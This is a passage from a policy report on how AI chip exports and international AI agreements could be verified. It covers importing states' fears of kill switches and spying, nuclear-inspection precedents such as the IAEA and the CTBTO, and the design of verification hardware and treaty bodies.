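| New rules after the sale | Control of the verifier's policy, firmware signing key | The exporter can forbid more places | The issuer can add conditions at each renewal |
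| Foreign law | Courts and agencies abroad; no key needed | A foreign agency can demand the results | A foreign agency can decide who may compute |

A location check that only reads data mainly raises the fears about spying and foreign law. Revealing where a commercial cloud company keeps its chips may be harmless, but the address of a military data centre can be a secret. An operating licence raises all four fears. The firmware signing key also matters to a state that has agreed only to location checks, because whoever holds the key could add a shutdown function in a later update.

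### China's inquiry into the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. The US government had just reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, citing Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025).

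A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that the regulator based its charge on what Americans had said. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had allegedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator did not cite a test of an H20 or describe a particular flaw.

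It was right about the lawmakers. When they introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they also said the technology for it already existed, according to Newsroom America. But that doesn't show that Nvidia had already built such a function into the H20. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would let someone access or control its chips remotely. Outsiders can't easily check this because much of Nvidia's firmware is closed, and the denial doesn't cover later firmware updates.

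Beijing soon discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

Beijing treated the more powerful H200 with similar caution after Washington allowed its sale in December 2025. The US Commerce Secretary said that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips by late April 2026, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), which was presented to a congressional commission. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay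 outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was three times the number Beijing was reportedly willing to approve in total. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

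Chinese officials reportedly allowed limited H200 purchases for training models but wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running them. Fear that a foreign power could shut down the chips could explain part of this policy. A shutdown during training would delay a new model, while a shutdown of chips running finished models would cut off services that people use every day. Lohn, a CSET researcher, suggests that China's leaders may fear losing foreign technology in a crisis, but this is an American's interpretation of their motives.

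The same policy also protects Chinese chipmakers from competition. Beijing would probably keep it even if there were convincing proof that Nvidia's chips had no shutdown function, because it also wants to depend less on American suppliers. In April 2026, China's Commerce Ministry objected more broadly to several US export-control bills, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and harming the international trading order, according to Xinhua's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026).

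### What other importers have said

The United Arab Emirates has publicly accepted close inspection. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that buy controlled American technology. These organisations must follow physical and cybersecurity rules and accept regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, presents the arrangement as a global benchmark for protecting chips and does not describe it as a loss of sovereignty.

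The UAE may still worry about foreign law. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces the security work of G42, an Emirati AI company, partly to the US Cloud Act of 2018. Under that law, American technology companies must comply with valid demands for customer data in criminal investigations, even for data they store abroad. Semafor reports that the UAE and other countries saw the Cloud Act and similar Chinese laws as eroding their control over data. This is a news outlet's account of those countries' views, and it is more about data than chips.

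CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* found that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships differ significantly in how much operational control the US has and how much sovereignty the host keeps. Neither partnership can therefore represent a single Gulf position.

Malaysia put some of the checking into its own law. In March 2025 its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips. That July his ministry began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips to get a Malaysian permit and give 30 days' notice. The permit serves an American aim, but Malaysian authorities enforce it, which addresses the objection to foreign law better than an American inspector would.

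The European Union's clearest complaint about US chip rules was that they restricted supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members. Senior European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US requirements.

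Europe has objected more strongly to foreign access to data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data held in the EU when handing it over would break European law. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. A European cloud company that had to send detailed chip records to Washington might face conflicting duties, though a serial number and rough location would reveal far less than a customer's files.

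India has mostly sought more American chips while trying to build its own. A joint statement in February 2026 promised more trade in GPUs. But India has also seen a foreign supplier cut off a service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case did not involve chips, but it showed that an American company could act on European sanctions against a business in India. In his Independence Day speech the next month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for Indian operating systems, cybersecurity and AI, though he did not mention the case.

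None of these governments appears to have taken a detailed public position on who should hold a chip's keys. American commentators often describe their likely objections instead. TechNet, a US technology industry group, argues that foreign governments could see remote checks as a threat to their data sovereignty. A commentary in DQIndia reports growing worries among US allies about American technology, but it calls those worries unfounded, and its examples concern software. These warnings may prove right, but they come from a debate about an American bill that much of the industry opposes, and they are weaker evidence than the documents importers have signed.

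### Promises and read-only checks

The United States could respond to importing states' fear of a shutdown by outlawing remote shutdown functions. Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either. A ban would help reassure allies, because it would expose a company to penalties for adding a hidden switch and give employees a legal reason to refuse. But Congress could repeal the ban in an emergency, and a rival would expect intelligence agencies to act in secret whatever the law said. Nvidia would also still hold the firmware signing key.

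Pakistan faced a more extreme version of this problem after the September 2001 attacks. The United States wanted to help protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons from theft or unauthorised use. One option was to share permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 2007 the New York Times reported that Pakistan suspected American technology inside its warheads might contain a secret kill switch. The United States did not share the locks, partly because of legal limits on helping another country with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan developed its own codes.

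Pakistan would not allow foreign technology inside its weapons, but it did accept other help in securing them, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. According to the newspaper, the programme had cost about $100 million, but Pakistan's secrecy about its weapons made it hard for American officials to see how it had spent the money.

The case is evidence only of a fear that such a switch existed. Nobody showed that it did, and much of the account came from unnamed officials. A nuclear weapon also has to work without warning in a war, possibly against the wishes of the country that supplied the lock. Few commercial data centres have to meet that requirement. Military ones might, and their owners could reasonably accept cameras at the entrance but refuse foreign firmware on their equipment.

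Another reply is to limit the verifier to reading data, so that it can't shut down the chips over a false alarm or political dispute. But the exporter would still have leverage over an importer that needs more chips and security fixes, because it could refuse to provide them.

A read-only check also does not prevent spying. The importer would want limits on how long Commerce could keep records of chip locations and users, and on who else could see them, but it would have trouble confirming that American officials had obeyed the limits.

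CSIS compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware whose keys officials could obtain. The proposal damaged trust in American technology, and foreign companies advertised their products as more private. The comparison fits a simple location check poorly, because the check does not let anyone decrypt a customer's work. It fits better for hardware that accepts firmware from abroad, because hostile firmware could copy that work before the chip encrypted it.

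### Local verifiers and inspected code

The importer's domestic regulator could also run the verifier. This would keep most sensitive information in the country and let local courts hear disputes, but the exporter would have to trust a government that might favour its own companies. The Emirati arrangement reduces that risk by involving both governments and outside validators, but it also exposes sensitive information to more parties.

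Hardware could do more of the checking locally. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a publicly backed research programme to develop chips like FlexHEG, which could prove that a workload met a rule without revealing the model or its training data. The three-year programme would cost about $30 million and aim for a working prototype that industry could develop further.

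Such chips would greatly reduce the fear of spying, but they might increase fears that chips could be disabled or their rules changed after purchase. If a chip's protective enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the chip's secrets and disable the chip. This would require no command from abroad, but a false alarm could still destroy an expensive chip that only a foreign company could replace. The chip would also accept updates to its rules. Ammann and Dalrymple see these updates as necessary because policy and threats change, but an importer may see them as a way to impose new conditions on chips it has already bought. Using shared keys to require the importer's signature on each update could prevent that, but it would also let the importer block a security fix.

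Importers that can't run everything themselves might ask to inspect the source code, the human-readable version of the firmware. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which opened a centre in Banbury in 2010 to examine the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff there held British security clearances. From 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw the centre and published yearly reports. The board also commissioned audits, which found that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

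In its 2019 report, the board described major defects that the centre had found in Huawei's software engineering, and could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so engineers fixing a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

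The inspectors also struggled to show that the code they had read was the code running in the networks. They needed to build the software from the source and get the same result as Huawei, but Huawei's build process made this difficult. Even if they had found no problems in the source, the equipment could have been running a different program.

AI chips have an advantage here, because inspectors could build the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the one in a chip's attestation. Nvidia would have to provide the complete source code and a build process that gives identical results each time. The inspectors would have to repeat the work for every update, and they would still have to trust the hardware that measured the firmware.

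The Banbury centre could improve Huawei's products but not settle the political question of whether Britain should depend on the company. In July 2020 Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new US sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to redesign its products with other chips. When a third country changes the supply chain in this way, even a well-run inspection system can lose its value.

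### Checks in return for access

Governments may accept controls they dislike if the controls get them better chips. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes this as an assumption behind the Biden administration's policy of offering computing power with conditions in the export licences. The UAE's later conduct supports that assumption. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

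At a meeting in March 2026, American officials called their commitments to the UAE "ironclad". These included continued access to chips, with demonstrable security compliance (Middle East AI News, *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). In July the United States went further and let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, receive advanced chips without individual licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

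This looks like a successful trade, but the Commerce Department gave other reasons for its July decision: the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. A country with less money and no similar military role might accept the same audits and get much less in return. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, also question what the United States received for loosening its controls.

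If an exporter removes the licence requirement before the checks have become routine, it gives up a simple way to enforce them. A more stable arrangement would increase access in stages and specify in advance which violations could reverse those increases. The importer would also need a promise that the exporter would not add new conditions to chips already delivered, except perhaps to fix a security flaw that both sides acknowledge.

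Huizenga's June text would leave room for such bargains. It directs Commerce to recommend any changes that would allow more flexible exports of chips with security mechanisms, but it doesn't guarantee those changes. CSIS prefers voluntary checks that would give trusted companies simpler access, though smugglers would have little reason to take part.

### Turning to Chinese suppliers

Critics of chip controls argue that importers will buy elsewhere if American conditions become too intrusive. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet partly over US control of the jet through its software. Cost was another reason, so their example may not show how chip importers would respond. CSIS also expects suppliers in Europe and Israel to benefit, but they don't yet offer an equivalent to Nvidia's full range for importers that want to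 train the largest models.

China is the more serious alternative. James reports that Chinese chips have taken over much of the home market as Beijing seeks independence in semiconductors. A large protected market gives their makers money and experience that could help them export. If they succeed, the United States will lose more influence each time it adds a condition.

But Chinese companies' purchases suggest that many buyers still prefer Nvidia. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. By then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product, with a combined list price above $35 billion, even though they have easier access to Chinese chips than anyone else and their government has urged them to use those chips.

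A country that switched to Huawei's chips could also face legal trouble and short supply. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew her remarks within a day. The US government had just warned that using those chips anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably violated the rules to obtain them. In June the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. That was an American estimate, and production may have grown considerably since.

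Recent agreements are also evidence against a general move away from American chips. In November 2026 Israel, the UAE and Qatar deepened their AI cooperation with Washington, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026). Their decision shows that close partners will accept American terms for now. It is weaker evidence of how countries less close to Washington would act, or of what would happen if American chips came with operating licences.

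Chinese chips would not remove the objection to foreign control either, because a Chinese company would hold the firmware signing key and China has its own laws on access to data held abroad. But a second supplier would give an importer bargaining power. If buying from Huawei were a credible option, Malaysia could demand that Nvidia let a Malaysian agency run the location checks. Under the June text, Commerce would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and the supply of foreign chips without such checks would be one factor in whether it could waive the requirements.

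## A neutral international agency

Governments that would refuse an American or Chinese verifier might accept an agency that belonged to no single state. Such agencies already check nuclear material and chemical weapons, but none exists for AI chips.

An international agency could apply one standard everywhere. Without a common standard, a Malaysian data centre with both Nvidia and Huawei chips might face an American procedure for some racks and a Chinese one for the rest. Through the agency, countries could also share the cost of specialists and of a laboratory that takes advanced chips apart, which few could afford alone.

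An international agency would also give countries outside a dispute findings they could use. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run, Brazil would have little reason to believe either government. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, correctly told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Other governments could cite this finding against the American case for war, although the United States still invaded Iraq within two weeks.

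### A standard and a registry

In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an international body for chips with these tamper-resistant enclosures. It would begin with an interim standard using existing security technology. A permanent standard would take longer, because every member would need confidence that nobody had hidden a weakness in the design. The body could review an open-source design such as OpenTitan and demand a reason for each choice, or its members could design something new together. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need a new design, since engineers have better methods for proving a processor's logic correct than for proving that a box resists tampering. Rival blocs could also each supply overlapping components.

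The body would keep a registry and send inspectors on random visits.

| Registered item | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG device | The registered owner still has it and nobody has tampered with it |
| Other AI chip | The registered owner still has it and it is not in a large unregistered cluster |
| Data centre | It contains no unregistered clusters |
| Chip factory | It is not making unregistered AI chips |
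| Chipmaking machine | It is still on its registered production line |

The registry has to include chip factories because a state that secretly made its own chips would not need to smuggle any. FlexHEG devices could also log when they were off, and owners would have to explain those periods, since someone planning to open a device would probably switch it off first.

The agency's representatives would watch production through cameras and in person. Some machines might need their authorisation to switch to a different design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and the agency would assign processors to test laboratories at random. It would also distribute finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker who had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it.

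### How many chips to test

As a last check on production, the body would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Testers would feed them unexpected inputs, try to set off the self-disabling mechanism and compare detailed images of some chips with the approved design. The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of devices sampled and n is the number of compromised devices. With p = 0.001, each compromised device has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample. The chance that 1,000 of them all escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the body would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching the batch. The table shows how this chance changes with the sampling rate and batch size.

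| Share sampled | 100 compromised | 1,000 compromised | 10,000 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A 37 per cent chance of missing the batch looks too high for a treaty. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second at full use, 1,000 chips at half use would reach 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Sampling three devices in 1,000 would raise the chance of catching the batch to 95 per cent. Even if the tests destroyed every sampled device, they would use up only 0.3 per cent of production.

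These figures assume that testers always recognise a compromised device. If they recognised only half, the 63 per cent would fall to 39 per cent. Sampling is also a poor defence against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model, and a sample of one in 1,000 would miss that device 99.9 per cent of the time. The earlier factory controls would have to stop such an attack.

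### A treaty body with two vetoes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes further, because its inspectors would also check what chips compute. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban most training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks.

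Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The state would give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the body certified its destruction, which would stop owners from reporting a smuggled chip as scrap.

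The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. The limit may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

This body would not be strictly neutral. Its executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, which would appoint the director-general, set the budget and each hold a veto. An Indian company planning a run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre. The draft also allows mechanisms to let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance, which would revive importing states' fear of a shutdown.

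Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by saying it reflects who holds power over AI. The arrangement is realistic, since neither country would let smaller states outvote it on this issue, but it treats states unequally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, because it requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. It still has 191 parties, though India has refused to join and calls it discriminatory.

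### A data centre that both sides watch

An agency could also run the site where rivals test each other's training records. Harack and colleagues outline a pass-or-fail system that needs a secure data centre separate from the company's own. For checks between rival states, they suggest putting it in a neutral country, under the control of that country or an international institution. Both sides would guard it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both.

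If software could not settle a question, human assessors could enter, examine the material both sides had agreed to show them, and report only yes or no. They might then be banned for several years from working for any state or leading AI company.

Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory if it feared an attack. A cheating state could use that right to end a test it was about to fail, so the treaty would have to treat an unexplained wipe as a failed test. The host country would also have some leverage because it could threaten to close the centre. Harack and colleagues would reduce that leverage by building several centres in different countries.

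Nobody has yet shown how to secure such a building against the best intelligence services. Harack and colleagues say the security problems have no publicly known robust solutions, and that mutual inspection would make them harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Two rivals might also manage without an agency. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an agency is desirable, but they think institutions are most valuable when three or more states must cooperate.

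### What the nuclear agency missed in Iraq

The IAEA is the usual model for these proposals. It compares the nuclear material a state declares with what inspectors measure, and uses cameras and seals to detect changes between visits. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The agency can report a state to the Security Council but can't force its way into a building.

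Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. They visited about twice a year and reported no diversion. After the war, with a Security Council mandate to search almost anywhere, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the complex they had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

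The agency then used more intelligence from member states and began wiping surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

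A chip registry could fail as the IAEA did in Iraq if inspectors accounted for every declared chip but missed an undeclared factory. A chip agency would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, because states may be unwilling to grant it later.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors into those sites since, and that the only Iranian site they inspected in the latest quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. The agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*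 (2026).

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and the agency has never seen the plant. It still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring can't proceed while the country faces military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access,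 according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Whoever is right, the agency can't replace the missing record just by returning. It has lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of where material has been. Such a gap might matter less for chips that kept signed logs, but only if the owner eventually handed over both the chips and the logs.

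Iran's position also raises a problem for any chip registry, because a list of data centres could serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues want states to consolidate their chips partly because this would make them easier to disable. A state that feared attack might refuse to supply the addresses. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, which its owner could then move to a secret location while sensors reported any tampering. They call the idea speculative, partly because the sensors' data might reveal the container's location.

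### Signed data from the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, in Vienna, has dealt with a similar problem. It collects data from more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world, which detect vibrations and sound waves or test the air for radioactive particles. Host countries operate most of the stations, so a host might alter the data to hide a nuclear test. A host might also worry that the equipment was transmitting its secrets.

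The host would worry more if the data were encrypted, because it could not read what was leaving its territory. The stations therefore send readable data with a digital signature, and the organisation certifies their keys. The host can read all the data but can't change any of it without being detected. Other member states can obtain the data and check the signatures themselves, so they don't have to trust the staff in Vienna.

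Someone could move the sensor or feed it false vibrations without invalidating its signature, so stations also have devices that detect tampering. Some signature methods leave room for a hidden message inside the signature. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered this in 1978 while examining a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many American missiles were in a field of silos. A cautious host would therefore want to approve the signature method as well as read the data.

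A chip agency could copy much of this. Chips would sign readable attestations, the host government would read and forward them, and any member could check them. The agency would also have to certify the chips' keys at the factory. Otherwise, it would depend on Nvidia's certificates, as other verifiers do.

Hosts can still stop sending data. After an explosion near a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting. But vibrations and radioactive particles cross borders, so stations elsewhere can often provide the missing evidence. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests without a station in North Korea. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad. Satellites may detect a data centre's heat, but that does not show what its chips are computing.

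### How computation differs from uranium

Ansari finds similarities between chips and nuclear material, including the small number of suppliers, but warns about the differences. The table includes some differences that Ansari does not list.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips and computation |
|---|---|---|
| At a border | Radiation can reveal it | Chips emit no such signal |
| After a violation | Particles can remain for years | A chip shows no trace unless it kept a log |
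| Amount that matters | The IAEA uses a fixed 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Product | Someone has to move it physically | Anyone with access can copy a trained model |
| Identity | One batch can replace another | Each chip can have its own secret key |

Only the last difference clearly helps the inspector. The fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability may cause the most trouble. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^22. An agency would therefore have to revise its thresholds often, and each revision could reopen the argument over the treaty. Under the draft treaty, the director-general could change a threshold immediately in an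 emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Late detection is much less useful for AI models than for uranium because models can be copied. A state can hand over a hidden stock of uranium once inspectors find it, but if inspectors find that a state has trained a forbidden model, they can't be sure they have found every copy.

### Time, money and secrets

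An agency would probably take years to create. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, although its monitoring network is already running. The chip mechanisms a treaty would need are also years away. Ansari warns that more countries may be able to make advanced chips without anyone's permission by then, perhaps as early as 2032.

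Inspectors could start work before the technology is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for better hardware. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, and keeping a registry would be useful even if the agency did nothing else at first.

But more physical access gives inspectors more opportunities to steal secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site and allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. These rules would not stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, so states would probably also want the right to reject individual inspectors, as they can with the IAEA. A state could abuse that right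 to exclude the most capable inspectors.

The agency would also rely on governments to tell it about hidden sites. Aarne and Petrie see national intelligence services as a useful extra defence, and cite Israel's discovery of a suspected Syrian reactor as a precedent. It is a poor precedent for cooperation, because Israel bombed the building in September 2007 and the IAEA received the intelligence only the following April, when there was much less to inspect. Governments may also share false information, as the Niger documents showed, so the agency would need analysts who could reject it.

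Governments that fund an agency can also pressure it. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, withheld funds for several months after other members rejected Israel's credentials in 1982. The draft treaty would increase this dependence by making the executive council's members pay the whole regular budget. A small levy on every new AI chip would be safer, provided no single government collected it.

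No existing agency has the expertise to inspect AI chips, and most people with that expertise work for chipmakers, AI companies or governments. An agency could hire them, but an engineer who expected to return to Nvidia or Huawei might be reluctant to embarrass a future employer. Long contracts and a waiting period before returning to the industry would help, but the agency would have to pay higher salaries. Counting chips and checking seals take much less training, so the agency could begin that work while it recruited specialists.

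Even a well-staffed agency would be a poor choice for enforcing American export controls. The controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China, which would presumably be a member and would have strong reason to oppose spending the agency's money on enforcing them.

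## Rival states checking each other

An international agency would still have to persuade the US and Chinese governments to trust its staff. The two governments could avoid that problem by inspecting each other with their own experts and equipment. Harack and colleagues note that under some agreements, a state must both show that it is complying and check that the other side is.

The case for having rival states check each other is that each state already trusts its own engineers. If American engineers tested a Chinese data centre with American instruments, the US government would not have to rely on inspectors appointed by someone else. China would have the same rights in the United States. Each side would also have a reason to inspect with restraint, because the other could retaliate.

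If the United States installed a verification device in a Chinese data centre, China would have to assume that the device might be spying, and the United States would have to assume that China might tamper with it once the inspectors had left. Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who discovered that digital signatures can carry hidden messages, worked on the same problem with seismic sensors.

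### Simmons's seismic sensor

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. With seismometers on each other's territory, they might have been able to verify a limit of ten kilotons or even one. As in the later test-ban network, the host country wants to read everything the sensor sends, and the monitoring country must be sure that the host hasn't altered the data. If the monitoring country accuses the host of cheating, other governments will want proof that the accuser didn't forge the data.

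A shared secret key cannot satisfy all of them. Suppose that the sensor and the monitor share a key, and the sensor adds 16 zeros to each 48-bit reading before encrypting the whole message. The monitor decrypts it and accepts it only if the zeros are there. Someone without the key would have about one chance in 65,000 of producing an acceptable forgery. But the host can't read the message without the key, and Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains why there is no good time to hand it over:

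- If the host gets the key before the message leaves, it can read the message but can also forge one.
- If it gets the key afterwards, it learns too late whether the sensor has sent something secret.

Other governments can't settle a dispute either, because the monitor also has the key and could have written the message itself.

Public-key signatures solve the host's problem because the host can read each message without having the private key that signs it. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes a version in which a tamper-proof module in the seismometer signs the data and sends them to both superpowers, and perhaps to a United Nations site.

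Whoever builds the sensor may keep a copy of the private key. If the monitor built it, a third government still can't rule out that the monitor made up an explosion. Simmons's solution, in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), is to chain two or more authentication systems, one from each party. Nobody can then forge a record undetected unless all the parties take part, and each party has to trust only the system it supplied. A similar American design from the 1970s, for sensors in missile silos, encrypted each message first with a Russian device and then with an American one. The parties exchanged keys only after all of them had stored a copy of the message.

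A dishonest sensor could still hide messages in its signatures. Some signature methods need a fresh random number for each message, and the sensor can use a secret message in place of that number. The signature still passes the host's check, but a monitor that knows the sensor's private key can extract the secret. In the two methods that Simmons examined in 1985, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000. A careful host would therefore want either a signature method that leaves the sensor no free choices or a say in choosing the random numbers.

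### Processors and enclosures from two blocs

Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar chain for FlexHEG chips. Each bloc would design and make a security processor to the same specification, and everything would pass through both processors. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

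Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc.

The lock is also dangerous because either bloc could shut down the other's chips by programming its own processor to disagree on purpose. Each side would then have the kill switch that importing states fear. A safer design would raise an alarm when the processors disagree and leave the chip running while both sides investigate, although a cheating bloc could use that time.

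A second design avoids the duplication by having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. American enclosures would protect Chinese chips, and vice versa. Each bloc would have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open, because its rival would be trying to open them.

The owner of the chips would have to trust that the enclosure wasn't spying and wouldn't disable the chips without cause. Aarne and Petrie think keeping the builder away from the chips would address many of these worries, since a backdoor is of little use to someone who can't reach it. They would not use this approach for the processor itself, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

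### Recording traffic without a shared processor

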